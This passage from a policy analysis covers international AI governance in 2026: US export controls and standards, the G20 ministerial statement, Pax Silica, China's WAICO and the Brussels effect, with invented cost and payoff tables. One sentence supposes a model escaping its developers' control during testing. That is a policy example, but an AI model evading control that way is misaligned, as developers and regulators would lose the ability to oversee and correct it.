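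Helberg used the occasion to propose "innovation sovereignty", which he defined, according to IANS, as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". He offered it as an alternative to what some governments call digital sovereignty, which means controlling every layer of the technology inside their own borders. Under his definition, a country that designs a good medical application on an American model is sovereign, even if it makes neither the model nor the chips.

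The economics are sound, because few countries could afford to build every layer and most would end up with worse technology if they tried. But many governments use "sovereignty" to mean that nobody else can switch off their hospitals' software, which Helberg's definition does not cover. On the day of the speech, the two Anthropic models that Washington had put under export controls were still unavailable worldwide.

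### What the G20 agreed in Chapel Hill

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, which gave the administration a chance to put its position to the other large economies. Before the innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) describes this as an argument about procedure, because Washington was asking others not to set up institutions that could write rules, while proposing none of its own. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

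The ministers agreed on a text the next day, and the UK government published it on 4 September (*G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "all 20 countries" had agreed, IANS (2026) reported. In the statement, ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. They also endorse the Carolina Principles, which favour applying existing sector rules to new technologies and adding new regulation only for problems those rules cannot address. Jiji Press (*G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*, 2026) interpreted this as a call to avoid rules that would hinder innovation.

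The United States got much of what it wanted, although the ministers did not adopt its request outright. Their statement neither creates an oversight body nor rules one out. In it, they accept "risk-based approaches" where appropriate and acknowledge the G20's earlier AI principles. The sovereignty clause protects American policy, but the EU can also cite it to defend the AI Act, and China can cite it to defend its own content rules.

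On standards, the ministers affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Competition works for qualities buyers can notice, such as price and accuracy. It helps less when a model assists a criminal in another country, because the people harmed did not choose the model. The ministers do encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI", which shared tests would need. They also hope to cut duplicate testing, but that passage is about using AI to compare product standards in other industries, not about countries accepting each other's tests of AI models.

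### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it described the partnership as "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. Eight months later, on 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement that they could not belong to both the American coalition and a competing one. Countries that joined Beijing's framework would be excluded from the American one, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). The draft says "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" but never names China, according to Stanciuc. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China replied that making countries choose would hinder global progress and serve nobody's interests, according to ChinaTechNews' *US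 Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

Kazakhstan had prompted the concern by signing the Pax Silica declaration in June and the agreement founding WAICO on 16 July. It is the only country known to have joined both.

The State Department appears not to have sent the letter. A week after the leak, it had not publicly adopted the draft's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Alekeyev's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) states that as of 9 November the letter "has not been sent" and that Kazakhstan was still working with both sides. The article is an opinion piece in a Kazakh newspaper, and Washington could have delivered the message privately. But other evidence suggests that Kazakhstan has faced no visible penalty. On 22 October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both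 the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still counted it among the 25 members of Pax Silica. Earlier that month, Kazakh companies had signed an initial agreement for a data centre with the local arm of Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia.

Washington has reason to hesitate because Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia. The letter may also have been aimed mainly at countries that had not yet joined both groups, since only one country had joined both.

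Kazakhstan is a good test of the theory that American exports spread American rules, because it depends heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because of a wait for an American export licence. RUSI adds that Kazakhstan's two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights that Meta published. Kazakhstan still joined WAICO, built another language model with the Chinese company 01.AI, and passed its own AI law, which requires the owners of AI systems to label synthetic content. Most of the leading systems for generating text, images and voices belong to American companies, so, as Alekeyev points out, Kazakhstan now has to negotiate with those companies over labelling.

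### The risk of leaving forums and markets to China

If Washington stands aside while others write AI rules, China can shape them to suit its own companies. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make this objection in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, although they share the administration's goal of helping American companies win foreign markets. Where another government copies China's rules on training data, content and registration, Chinese developers already know how to comply, while American developers face extra costs. They give the example of a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that scores models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. They acknowledge that China's diplomacy may be more performance than substance, but argue that Beijing would still gain goodwill from it.

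In *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, Knight (2025) agrees with Vance that heavy regulation can stifle innovation. But Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), wants the US government to put more people and money into ISO's work on AI terms and definitions of risk, and to keep leading the international network of safety institutes.

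Carnegie warns about markets more than forums. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud companies typically charge 20% to 40% less than American ones, and a "good enough" Chinese model may satisfy a ministry that does not need the best. Chinese infrastructure can then bring in Chinese standards, just as the administration expects American products to spread American ones. A year before the draft letter, Carnegie also warned against demanding exclusive loyalty. If the United States refused to coexist with Chinese technology, it might have to settle for small partners such as Costa Rica or Uruguay and lose Indonesia or Nigeria.

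Landau's June speech comes closest to a reply. Landau said that when the United States "unleashes its private sector" and works with countries that do the same, "no state-directed rival can keep pace." This is a claim about who will build better products, and it depends on buyers preferring them even at a higher price. It does not address a government that buys American models and also adopts a Chinese testing standard.

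A better defence is that the administration has not left the forums altogether. Under the Action Plan, officials are to use American influence in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian governments, and the United States hosted the talks in Chapel Hill and secured language it liked. A supporter could add that a UN forum has little power over frontier models without the United States, where most of their developers are based, and that American participation would only lend it authority. That seems right about bodies that can only talk. It is less convincing about ISO and the ITU, because their committees will finish their specifications whether or not enough Americans attend, and governments can then make those specifications binding.

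## The case of states that resist US standards

Many governments do not want to take their AI rules from the United States. Some object to what the rules say. They may think that testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons overlooks the fraud that worries their own police, or that voluntary commitments are too weak. Others would object to rules written by the United States even if they agreed with all of the content. The United States can address the first objection by redrafting its rules, but it can address the second only by letting other countries help write them.

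### China's case for common rules and common access

China's leaders argue that AI affects every country, so no single country should write the rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "a symphony of international cooperation" on AI instead of a solo by one country, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). A month earlier, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers", China Daily reported. China has also told the United Nations that a few developed countries must not dictate global AI rules, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, which summarises a Chinese institute's paper.

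The other half of China's case is about access. In its July 2025 action plan, China called AI "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Economists use "public good" for something that people can use without paying and without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse beam. Unlike a closed model that requires a paid account, an open-weight model comes close to this because anyone can download it and one copy does not use up another, although the computers that run it still cost money.

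A government that depends on American models cannot easily reject the rules that come with them. Xi made a related complaint in Shanghai that certain countries had "overstretched" the idea of national security to restrict access to their technology, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). He was referring to US export controls.

This is a strong argument for open weights, but a weaker one for relying on China to supply them. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek can stop publishing their models whenever they choose. Tanner and colleagues report that specialists at a July meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI had already noticed Chinese developers moving towards a mixture of open and closed releases under commercial pressure. If the companies stopped, users would keep the models they had downloaded but would have no right to later ones.

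### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. China presented it as a response to calls from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to narrow the digital technology gap, according to CGTN (2026). Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi then promoted the idea at the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

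Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* that the Chinese government counted 38 founding members by November. China became the first member to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

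Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching AI suppliers with buyers among its members, helping countries build skills, supporting open-source development, and coordinating "governance rules and technical standards". A council of all members makes decisions, with support from a secretariat in Shanghai. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and the council can also accept money from companies and individuals.

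The council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and as few as 18 can pass a decision. The formal rules therefore give China no veto. Kenya would have a vote on any testing standard that WAICO adopted, but none on the standards of Hassabis's American testing body. This vote is the most concrete advantage WAICO offers a government that objects to US-written standards.

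The advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. China proposed the organisation, recruited its members and hosts its headquarters, and Magliveras describes it as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and if no other country ratified, two members could outvote the third on everything.

Critics doubt that WAICO will do much. Participants at the July forum called it more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments, and said that it had no Western and few African members. The remark about Africa was mistaken, or at least harsh, because 10 of the first 29 signatories were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Togo, Sudan and Tanzania later raised the total to 13 of the continent's 54 countries. The remark about the West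 is more accurate, since none of the eight later signatories belongs to the G7 or the EU. WAICO therefore lacks the countries with the most influence over frontier developers, apart from China.

The criticism that the agreement's obligations are weak is also correct. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would require a member to test a model, report an accident or stop a release. The agreement contains no such rules, though it would let members write them later.

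The closest thing to a Chinese reply is a November commentary from the state newspaper Guangming Daily, republished by Economic Daily as *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026). It argues that China did not set up WAICO for show, citing China's ratification of the agreement within four months. It adds that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance and that WAICO gives them a permanent way to take part. This is a fair answer to doubts about China's sincerity, but the agreement still imposes few duties.

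China can instead point to practical help. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. Some participants at the July forum thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy, which seems right. A defender of WAICO could also argue that the main US federal instruments on frontier AI are voluntary, so WAICO's weak obligations are a poor reason to prefer Washington's plans to Beijing's.

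China's claim to want the United Nations at the centre is harder to reconcile with WAICO, which is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although its members have agreed to promote convergence with the UN's work. After Washington's draft letter on choosing sides leaked, a Chinese trade specialist quoted in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) warned that American pressure could produce two separate sets of AI standards. WAICO could have the same effect by coordinating technical standards among 38 countries without the United States or the EU.

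### Developing countries want a say, and capacity first

Many developing countries argue that the people affected by AI should help write its rules. If criminals used a model built in California to empty bank accounts in Lusaka, for example, Zambia's police could pursue the criminals, but its parliament would have little power over the developer, which would have tested the model under rules that Zambians had no vote on.

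One practical reason to agree with states that resist US standards is that people who write tests look for the dangers they know. Caixin Global reported that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, asked in Shanghai for AI that would help fight online fraud and human trafficking. American officials could design an excellent test of whether a model helps make a pathogen but not think to test how well it runs a romance scam in Thai. Thailand would notice the omission if it had a seat on the committee that writes the tests.

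The same governments often want capacity, meaning computing power, trained staff and access to good models, before safety rules. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power. The UN's scientific panel takes a broader view of capacity, which includes the ability to influence how AI develops as well as to use it.

The best argument for this order is that a safety rule is hard to use without people who understand it. A health ministry with no AI engineers cannot judge a supplier's safety certificate, so it has to trust the supplier or the foreign government that issued it. Countries where few people use AI also lose little from its misuse at home, and by going without it they miss what could be large gains from better diagnosis or crop advice.

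These governments got their largest hearing at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly created the dialogue, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia led it. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discussed AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and oversight. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. In Shanghai ten days later, he said the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development.

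Six months of consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The result suggests that a framework built only around safety tests would leave out what governments want most. It does not cleanly measure opinion in developing countries, though, because the group includes rich governments and submissions were voluntary. The ranking also makes the two aims look more opposed than they are, since an engineer who learns to run a model for Zambia's health ministry also learns much of what is needed to test one.

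People who put safety first can reply that a dangerous model could appear before Zambia has trained its engineers, and that a small country could adopt a foreign test today at almost no cost. That is a good reason to use foreign tests in the meantime, but it does not justify excluding Zambia from decisions about what to test for next.

The United States is closer to these governments' views on AI than its absence from WAICO might suggest. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser sent to Geneva by Washington, spoke about adoption and economic growth. A minister whose first priority is capacity would probably find that message more appealing than a speech about catastrophic risk. El Salvador, whose ambassador helped lead the UN dialogue, had joined Pax Silica less than two weeks earlier. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement a month after taking part in the G7's discussions in France. These countries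 want a say in the rules, but they seem happy to accept technology and invitations from several sides.

The UN offers them a voice but little power. Magliveras argues that its current AI initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The General Assembly has provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Some participants at the July forum in Geneva saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract, which was almost unavoidable because the forum had no rule to vote on and no money to distribute.

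### The case for writing AI law at home

Several democracies resist US standards on grounds of sovereignty. An AI law involves political choices, such as how much risk a hospital may take with a new system or when a model may refuse a lawful request. Voters can remove their own legislators for choosing badly, but not the members of an American testing body, which would answer to the US government or to the companies that paid for it. Those companies also compete with local ones, so a parliament that imported their rules would give foreign competitors influence over its own market.

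The European Union has been the most open in defending the right to set its own rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The European Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In her State of the Union address that September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe set its own digital and environmental standards and would always decide for itself.

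The EU's AI Act shows why it matters who writes AI rules. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. When the EU later decided that some duties on high-risk systems were coming too soon, it could postpone them through its own legislature. If it had depended on an American rule, it would have had to ask Washington for the delay.

European officials also object to the content of US standards. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules one after another to attract companies. A compulsory American test with independent reviewers would address much of that concern.

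Brazil had a sharper dispute with Washington. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replied that Brazil was sovereign and would not accept outside control of its institutions. The dispute gave Brazil a reason to worry about depending on American goodwill for any digital rule, though it was not about frontier models. In the same week as the tariff announcement, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China and India, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro asking for global AI governance that respected national regulations and the UN Charter. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement a year later.

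India has little reason to object to light American AI rules, which are close to what it prefers, but it still wants to write its own. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and do not call for a general AI statute, much as Kratsios recommends. But they also propose a risk assessment framework specific to India, based on evidence of harm there. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi made national sovereignty one of five principles for AI.

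South Korea apparently sees no contradiction between keeping its own AI law and working closely with the United States. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative for Korean officials to deal with. The government also chose five Korean teams in August 2025 to build what it calls sovereign AI models. But South Korea also buys American chips, and in December 2025 it became one of the first signatories of Pax Silica, an American partnership.

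Companies also lobby their own governments, which weakens the sovereignty argument. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. An EU law can still serve the industry it regulates, although European voters have more power to change it than to change a US standard.

The sovereignty argument is strong against binding limits written in Washington, but fairly weak against shared tests that each country can inspect and stop using. A government that accepts a foreign test result still decides for itself whether to allow the model. It gives up much more control if its parliament accepts foreign limits on what a developer may release.

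These governments do accept some rules written abroad. In practice, they defend the freedom to choose a rule and later change it. Brazil's legislators, for example, chose to copy much of the EU's data protection law and could amend their version afterwards. The EU itself expects foreign developers to obey its AI Act, even though their own countries had no vote on it.

### How far redrafting could go

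Washington could rewrite Hassabis's testing plan to satisfy foreign critics. It could add a test for scams in Thai and other widely spoken languages, which would help Thailand. It could make the tests compulsory from the start and publish the methods, which would reassure the EU. It could also pay for testing laboratories in Africa and Southeast Asia, so that governments there would get capacity along with the safety rules.

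Washington would give up little control by making these changes. The American body would still choose the tests and could drop the Thai test next year. India would still want its own framework, and Brazil would still be wary because of the tariffs. To satisfy them, Washington would have to give other governments votes on the tests, let their experts inspect the results, and promise not to punish a country that left. Altman's forum would include government representatives, which is a step towards this, but its description as "US-led" leaves unclear how much they could decide.

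China might resist US standards even if it had a vote on them. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 for their first high-profile talks on AI, the Americans came to discuss frontier risks and the Chinese turned the conversation to export controls, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*. Some of Beijing's resistance to American standards is therefore resistance to American chip policy. A standards body cannot settle that dispute, because a better test or a fairer committee would not give China more chips.

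Democracies have their own reasons to distrust jointly written standards. In a body with one vote per country, governments that censor their citizens would help decide what counts as safe. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Chinese officials have so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of protecting the regime. An international committee could keep regime protection out of a common standard by covering only a few dangers that all members recognise, such as pathogens and cyberattacks. Whether governments recognise the same dangers is therefore an important test of how strong the resistance is.

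### Do they accept the same list of risks?

Amodei's proposed tests largely cover the same risks as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. He wants tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The code lists the first three among its four main systemic risks, although it groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Its fourth is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

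China's lists overlap with both. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Participants at the July forum noted that the international scientific reports' main categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference calls on countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The Chinese institute's paper summarised by PolicyCN criticises American policy throughout, but it names models that could help to make biological weapons as a suitable subject for joint governance.

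The overlap extends to some of the people most worried about AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, was in the audience for Xi's speech. He reportedly told an acquaintance that he could have written the part about safety.

Governments agree less on priorities, since a government can accept that AI might help someone build a weapon and still spend its money on something else. Chinese regulation concentrates on harm to consumers, children and businesses, and *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* judges it inadequate on large-scale frontier risks. Participants at the July forum disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI. Thailand's leader spoke about scams, and most governments in the UN consultation put capacity ahead of safety.

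Countries that list similar AI risks are already close to agreeing on shared terms. To share a test, they would also need to agree on which questions to ask, what score is too dangerous and whose laboratory to trust. China has begun to make its own offer of cooperation on testing. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. The academy also produced the safety benchmark with a category for sensitive politics. Another country could still use the academy's hacking tests and leave out the political ones if it could see the questions and had engineers to run them.

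## Whether rule-making power comes from hosting developers, market size or alternatives

Governments that worry about the same dangers still have to decide whose test to use. Hosting the developers gives a government the most power over what happens inside a lab, and the case for US-led rules assumes that it also gives Washington the strongest claim to set them. But a large market gives a government the most power over what companies sell, and it can spread that government's rules abroad, as the EU has shown with privacy and chemicals. A country that has neither the developers nor the market can still refuse a rule if it has other models to use. Whether another government accepts a rule from the host or the large market therefore depends heavily on how well it can manage without that host's models or access to that market.

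### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). When the EU writes a rule for its own market, foreign companies change their products to keep selling there, and many then sell the changed product everywhere (de facto diffusion). They would often prefer a laxer rule, but losing their European customers would cost them more. De facto diffusion can lead to de jure diffusion, because companies that have paid to comply have a reason to ask their own governments for the same rule, so that local competitors have to pay too.

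Market size alone does not produce the effect. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford names five conditions, the first of which is a market that is large compared with a company's other sales. For example, an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed little for American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean carmakers had many European customers and adapted.

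The second condition is regulatory capacity, which means officials who understand the product and can punish a company that breaks the rule. The third is that the rule must be stricter than other countries' rules, because a company that meets the strictest rule usually satisfies the rest. American consumer and environmental rules were stricter than other countries' until the 1980s, when the EU began to adopt tighter ones. Bradford argues that the United States could replace European standards only by adopting stricter ones.

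The fourth condition is that the rule applies to something that cannot move away. European shoppers stay in Europe however strict its toy safety rules become, but a shipowner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another. Finally, companies must find it impossible or unprofitable to make different versions for different markets. Otherwise, a company would follow EU rules in Europe and carry on as before elsewhere.

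The United States meets more of these conditions in AI than the term "Brussels effect" suggests. Its economy is now considerably larger than the EU's, and few frontier developers could do without American customers. Its regulators in other industries are experienced, although CAISI is small and recently had no head. It clearly lacks a strict federal rule, but Hassabis's proposed test would supply one if it became compulsory.

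### What a market can reach and what a host can reach

A market's power over a company depends on the company's wish to sell there. The EU can use this power to influence what happens inside an American lab, since the AI Act requires the developer of a powerful general-purpose model to evaluate it and protect it against theft. But the EU has little power over a model that no European customer uses, such as one that a lab uses only to write its own software and run its own experiments.

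A government that hosts AI developers can act before a model is sold. It can require a company to report a training run, let inspectors into a data centre, or stop staff from using a model that has behaved dangerously. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, already does a little of this. Under SB 53, large developers must cover the risks of using their models internally in their safety frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. They must also describe how they secure unreleased models. American police and intelligence agencies would also handle a theft from a data centre in Texas, regardless of any EU security rules.

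This power matters most for dangers that arise before release. If a model escapes its developers' control during testing, a European ban on selling it comes too late. A market regulator is better placed to deal with software that unfairly rejects job applicants, because the harm happens where the employer uses the software. The host government may not hear of that harm.

Hosting developers also has a weakness as a source of rule-making power, because companies can move training more easily than they can move their customers. A company that disliked an American limit could train its next model in the Gulf. Leaving completely would be hard, since the company would need to move its researchers and obtain chips that fall under US export controls, but the threat to leave could still make Washington more cautious about strict rules.

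Hosting developers also gives a country more power to stop things than to make others act. The Commerce Department can prevent an American company from serving a hospital in São Paulo, but the hospital will ask its other suppliers for an American test certificate only if it or the Brazilian government wants one.

### When one rule is cheaper than two

Invented figures show how a company decides whether to follow a foreign rule everywhere. Suppose an American developer earns $900 million a year in the EU, before the cost of complying with EU rules. A new EU rule requires the developer to change how it trains its models. Complying only for European customers would cost $100 million a year, and keeping a second version for everyone else would cost another $80 million, for a total of $180 million. Following the rule worldwide would cost $150 million a year, including lost sales to customers elsewhere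 who wanted the old version. That is $30 million less than keeping two versions, so the company stays in the EU and follows the rule worldwide.

The result changes if the second version is cheap or if the company earns little in Europe:

| Invented case ($ million a year) | Complying in the EU only, plus keeping two versions | One rule worldwide | Earnings in the EU | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
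| Training rule, large European business | 100 + 80 = 180 | 150 | 900 | One rule worldwide |
| Labelling rule, large European business | 100 + 10 = 110 | 150 | 900 | Two versions |
| Training rule, small European business | 100 + 80 = 180 | 150 | 120 | Leave the EU |

In the last row, even the cheaper way to comply costs $30 million more than the company earns in Europe. American carmakers had a similar reason to ignore the directive on recyclable parts.

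The table omits the option of staying, breaking the rule and risking a fine. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% for general-purpose models would be $600 million. If the chance of that fine were one in ten each year, breaking the rule would cost $60 million a year on average, well below the $150 million for complying. If the chance were one in two, it would cost $300 million, twice as much as complying. Regulatory capacity therefore matters as much as the text of the law.

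For AI, the cost of a second version depends on how early in development a rule applies. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call an early split "early forking" and note that the company may then have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel. A rule about training data could force such a split. A label on AI-generated pictures is added at the end, so software can include it for users in Paris but not for users in Chicago.

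Security is even harder to divide by market. If a developer stores only one set of model parameters, protecting them from theft for European users protects them for everyone else too. Test results also apply across markets, because a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen in Berlin will do so in Boston. But a company can still choose different release dates. It can release the model in the United States in March and in Europe in June, after completing the European paperwork, so a European test does not by itself delay the release elsewhere.

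Companies have also kept products out of Europe altogether. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable European regulation, although its main dispute was about data protection law. Meta kept selling advertising there. Companies can withhold one product and keep selling others, so they lose less business than one might expect.

### When a partner accepts the host's rule

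Besides cost, a government choosing between its own rule and another country's has to weigh its preference for its own rule against the benefits of sharing one. Suppose the United States, which hosts the developers, and a partner country each prefer a different test for frontier models. Both would gain from using the same test, because developers would take it only once and each government could use the other's results. We can represent the payoffs with invented points. If both use the host's test, the host gets 10 and the partner gets 6. If both use the partner's test, the host gets 6 and the partner gets 10. If they use different tests, each gets 4.

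If the host moves first and adopts its own test, the partner can follow and get 6 or refuse and get 4. So the partner follows, and the host gets the outcome it wanted. The partner would have preferred that both use its own test, but the host's first move ruled that out.

Now change only what each side gets when the tests do not match:

| Payoffs without a match (host, partner) | If the host adopts its own test | If the host adopts the partner's test | What the host does |
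|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | Partner follows: 10, 6 | Partner matches: 6, 10 | Adopts its own test, which becomes common |
| 4, 7 | Partner refuses: 4, 7 | Partner matches: 6, 10 | Adopts the partner's test, which becomes common |
| 7, 7 | Partner refuses: 7, 7 | Partner matches: 6, 10 | Keeps its own test, and no common rule results |

A partner with a fallback of 7 has no reason to accept 6. If the host still has a fallback of only 4, it does better to give way and get 6. If the host also has a fallback of 7, neither side will give way. The host has the same developers in all three rows, so hosting alone does not decide the result.

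Open-weight models and domestic developers give partner countries an alternative if they lose access to American models. A country that was cut off for rejecting an American test could run a Chinese open-weight model that is only months behind, or pay a local company such as France's Mistral. An older model may be nearly as good for translating letters or summarising medical records. But a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models would be hurt much more by the gap, so its government has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

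The United States could gain leverage by threatening to withhold models and chips. This might lower the partner's payoff without a match from 7 to 5, so the partner would accept the American test for a payoff of 6. But the threat would also cost American companies sales and give the partner a reason to find other suppliers before the next dispute.

An offer can work better than a threat. Where both sides have a fallback of 7, they get 14 points in total without a match and 16 with one. The host could give the partner 2 points' worth of chips, training or money in return for using the American test. Each would then have 8, which is more than its fallback. This works only if the partner believes that the benefits will continue after it has changed its law.

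The game also assumes that the host moves first, and the United States has not clearly done so in frontier AI. The EU already has binding duties for general-purpose models, while the US federal government does not, and a proposal does not commit Washington as a law would. If the partner moved first with both fallbacks at 4, the partner's test would become the common one by the same reasoning.

One side may also want a common rule more than the other. *International regulatory interaction* criticises the usual version of this game for assuming that both want it equally. The current US administration seems fairly content without common rules, so its fallback is closer to 7 than to 4. A serious accident with an AI model could lower that figure quickly.

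### Krasner, and the bargaining that comes before enforcement

Stephen Krasner made the general argument behind this game in *Life on the Pareto Frontier*, a 1991 article about radio, telecommunications and satellites. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the first row of the table, both common tests are on the frontier, and failing to match is not. Many scholars had studied how states could reach the frontier by sharing information and catching cheats. Krasner thought that in global communications states mainly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that their relative power decided the choice.

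Power did not always produce a common rule. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles, and some were so much stronger than others that they did as they pleased. States did set up common rules where power was more evenly spread and they needed to coordinate, as in dividing up radio frequencies. Some states later gained bargaining power from new technologies and reopened the old arrangements. Open-weight models could have a similar effect on any bargain that rests on American control of access.

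In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that governments usually face both the problem of choosing a rule and the problem of cheating, rather than only one of them, because they first have to agree on a deal and then have to enforce it. If governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more reason to keep an agreement, since they would lose later cooperation by cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because the terms will bind them for years.

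A permanent AI testing body would be harder to agree on than a trial arrangement. India, for example, might accept an American test for two years but resist the same test if it expected to use it for 20. A fixed date for renegotiation would reduce what countries risk by agreeing, but it would also leave developers less certain about future rules.

### Agreement among large markets, and reasons to copy

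The political scientist Daniel Drezner also treats market size as central, but he expects less from a single market than Bradford does. In *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, he argues that whether rules work globally depends on whether the governments of the largest markets agree. Writing in 2007, he counted the United States and the EU as those governments.

Genetically modified crops are the most useful of Drezner's cases for AI because the United States dominated production. That dominance was not enough to make American rules the international standard. American producers could refuse to grow what Europeans wanted, but they could not make Europeans buy their crops, so the EU was able to keep its stricter rules. Neither side persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules.

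Bradford argues, against Drezner, that when large markets have different rules, the stricter rule prevails in practice if all five of her conditions hold, even if the governments never agree. Much of their disagreement depends on whether companies can split their products by market. For AI, this suggests that Drezner is the better guide to rules about labels and content, which companies can apply country by country, and Bradford to rules about security or training.

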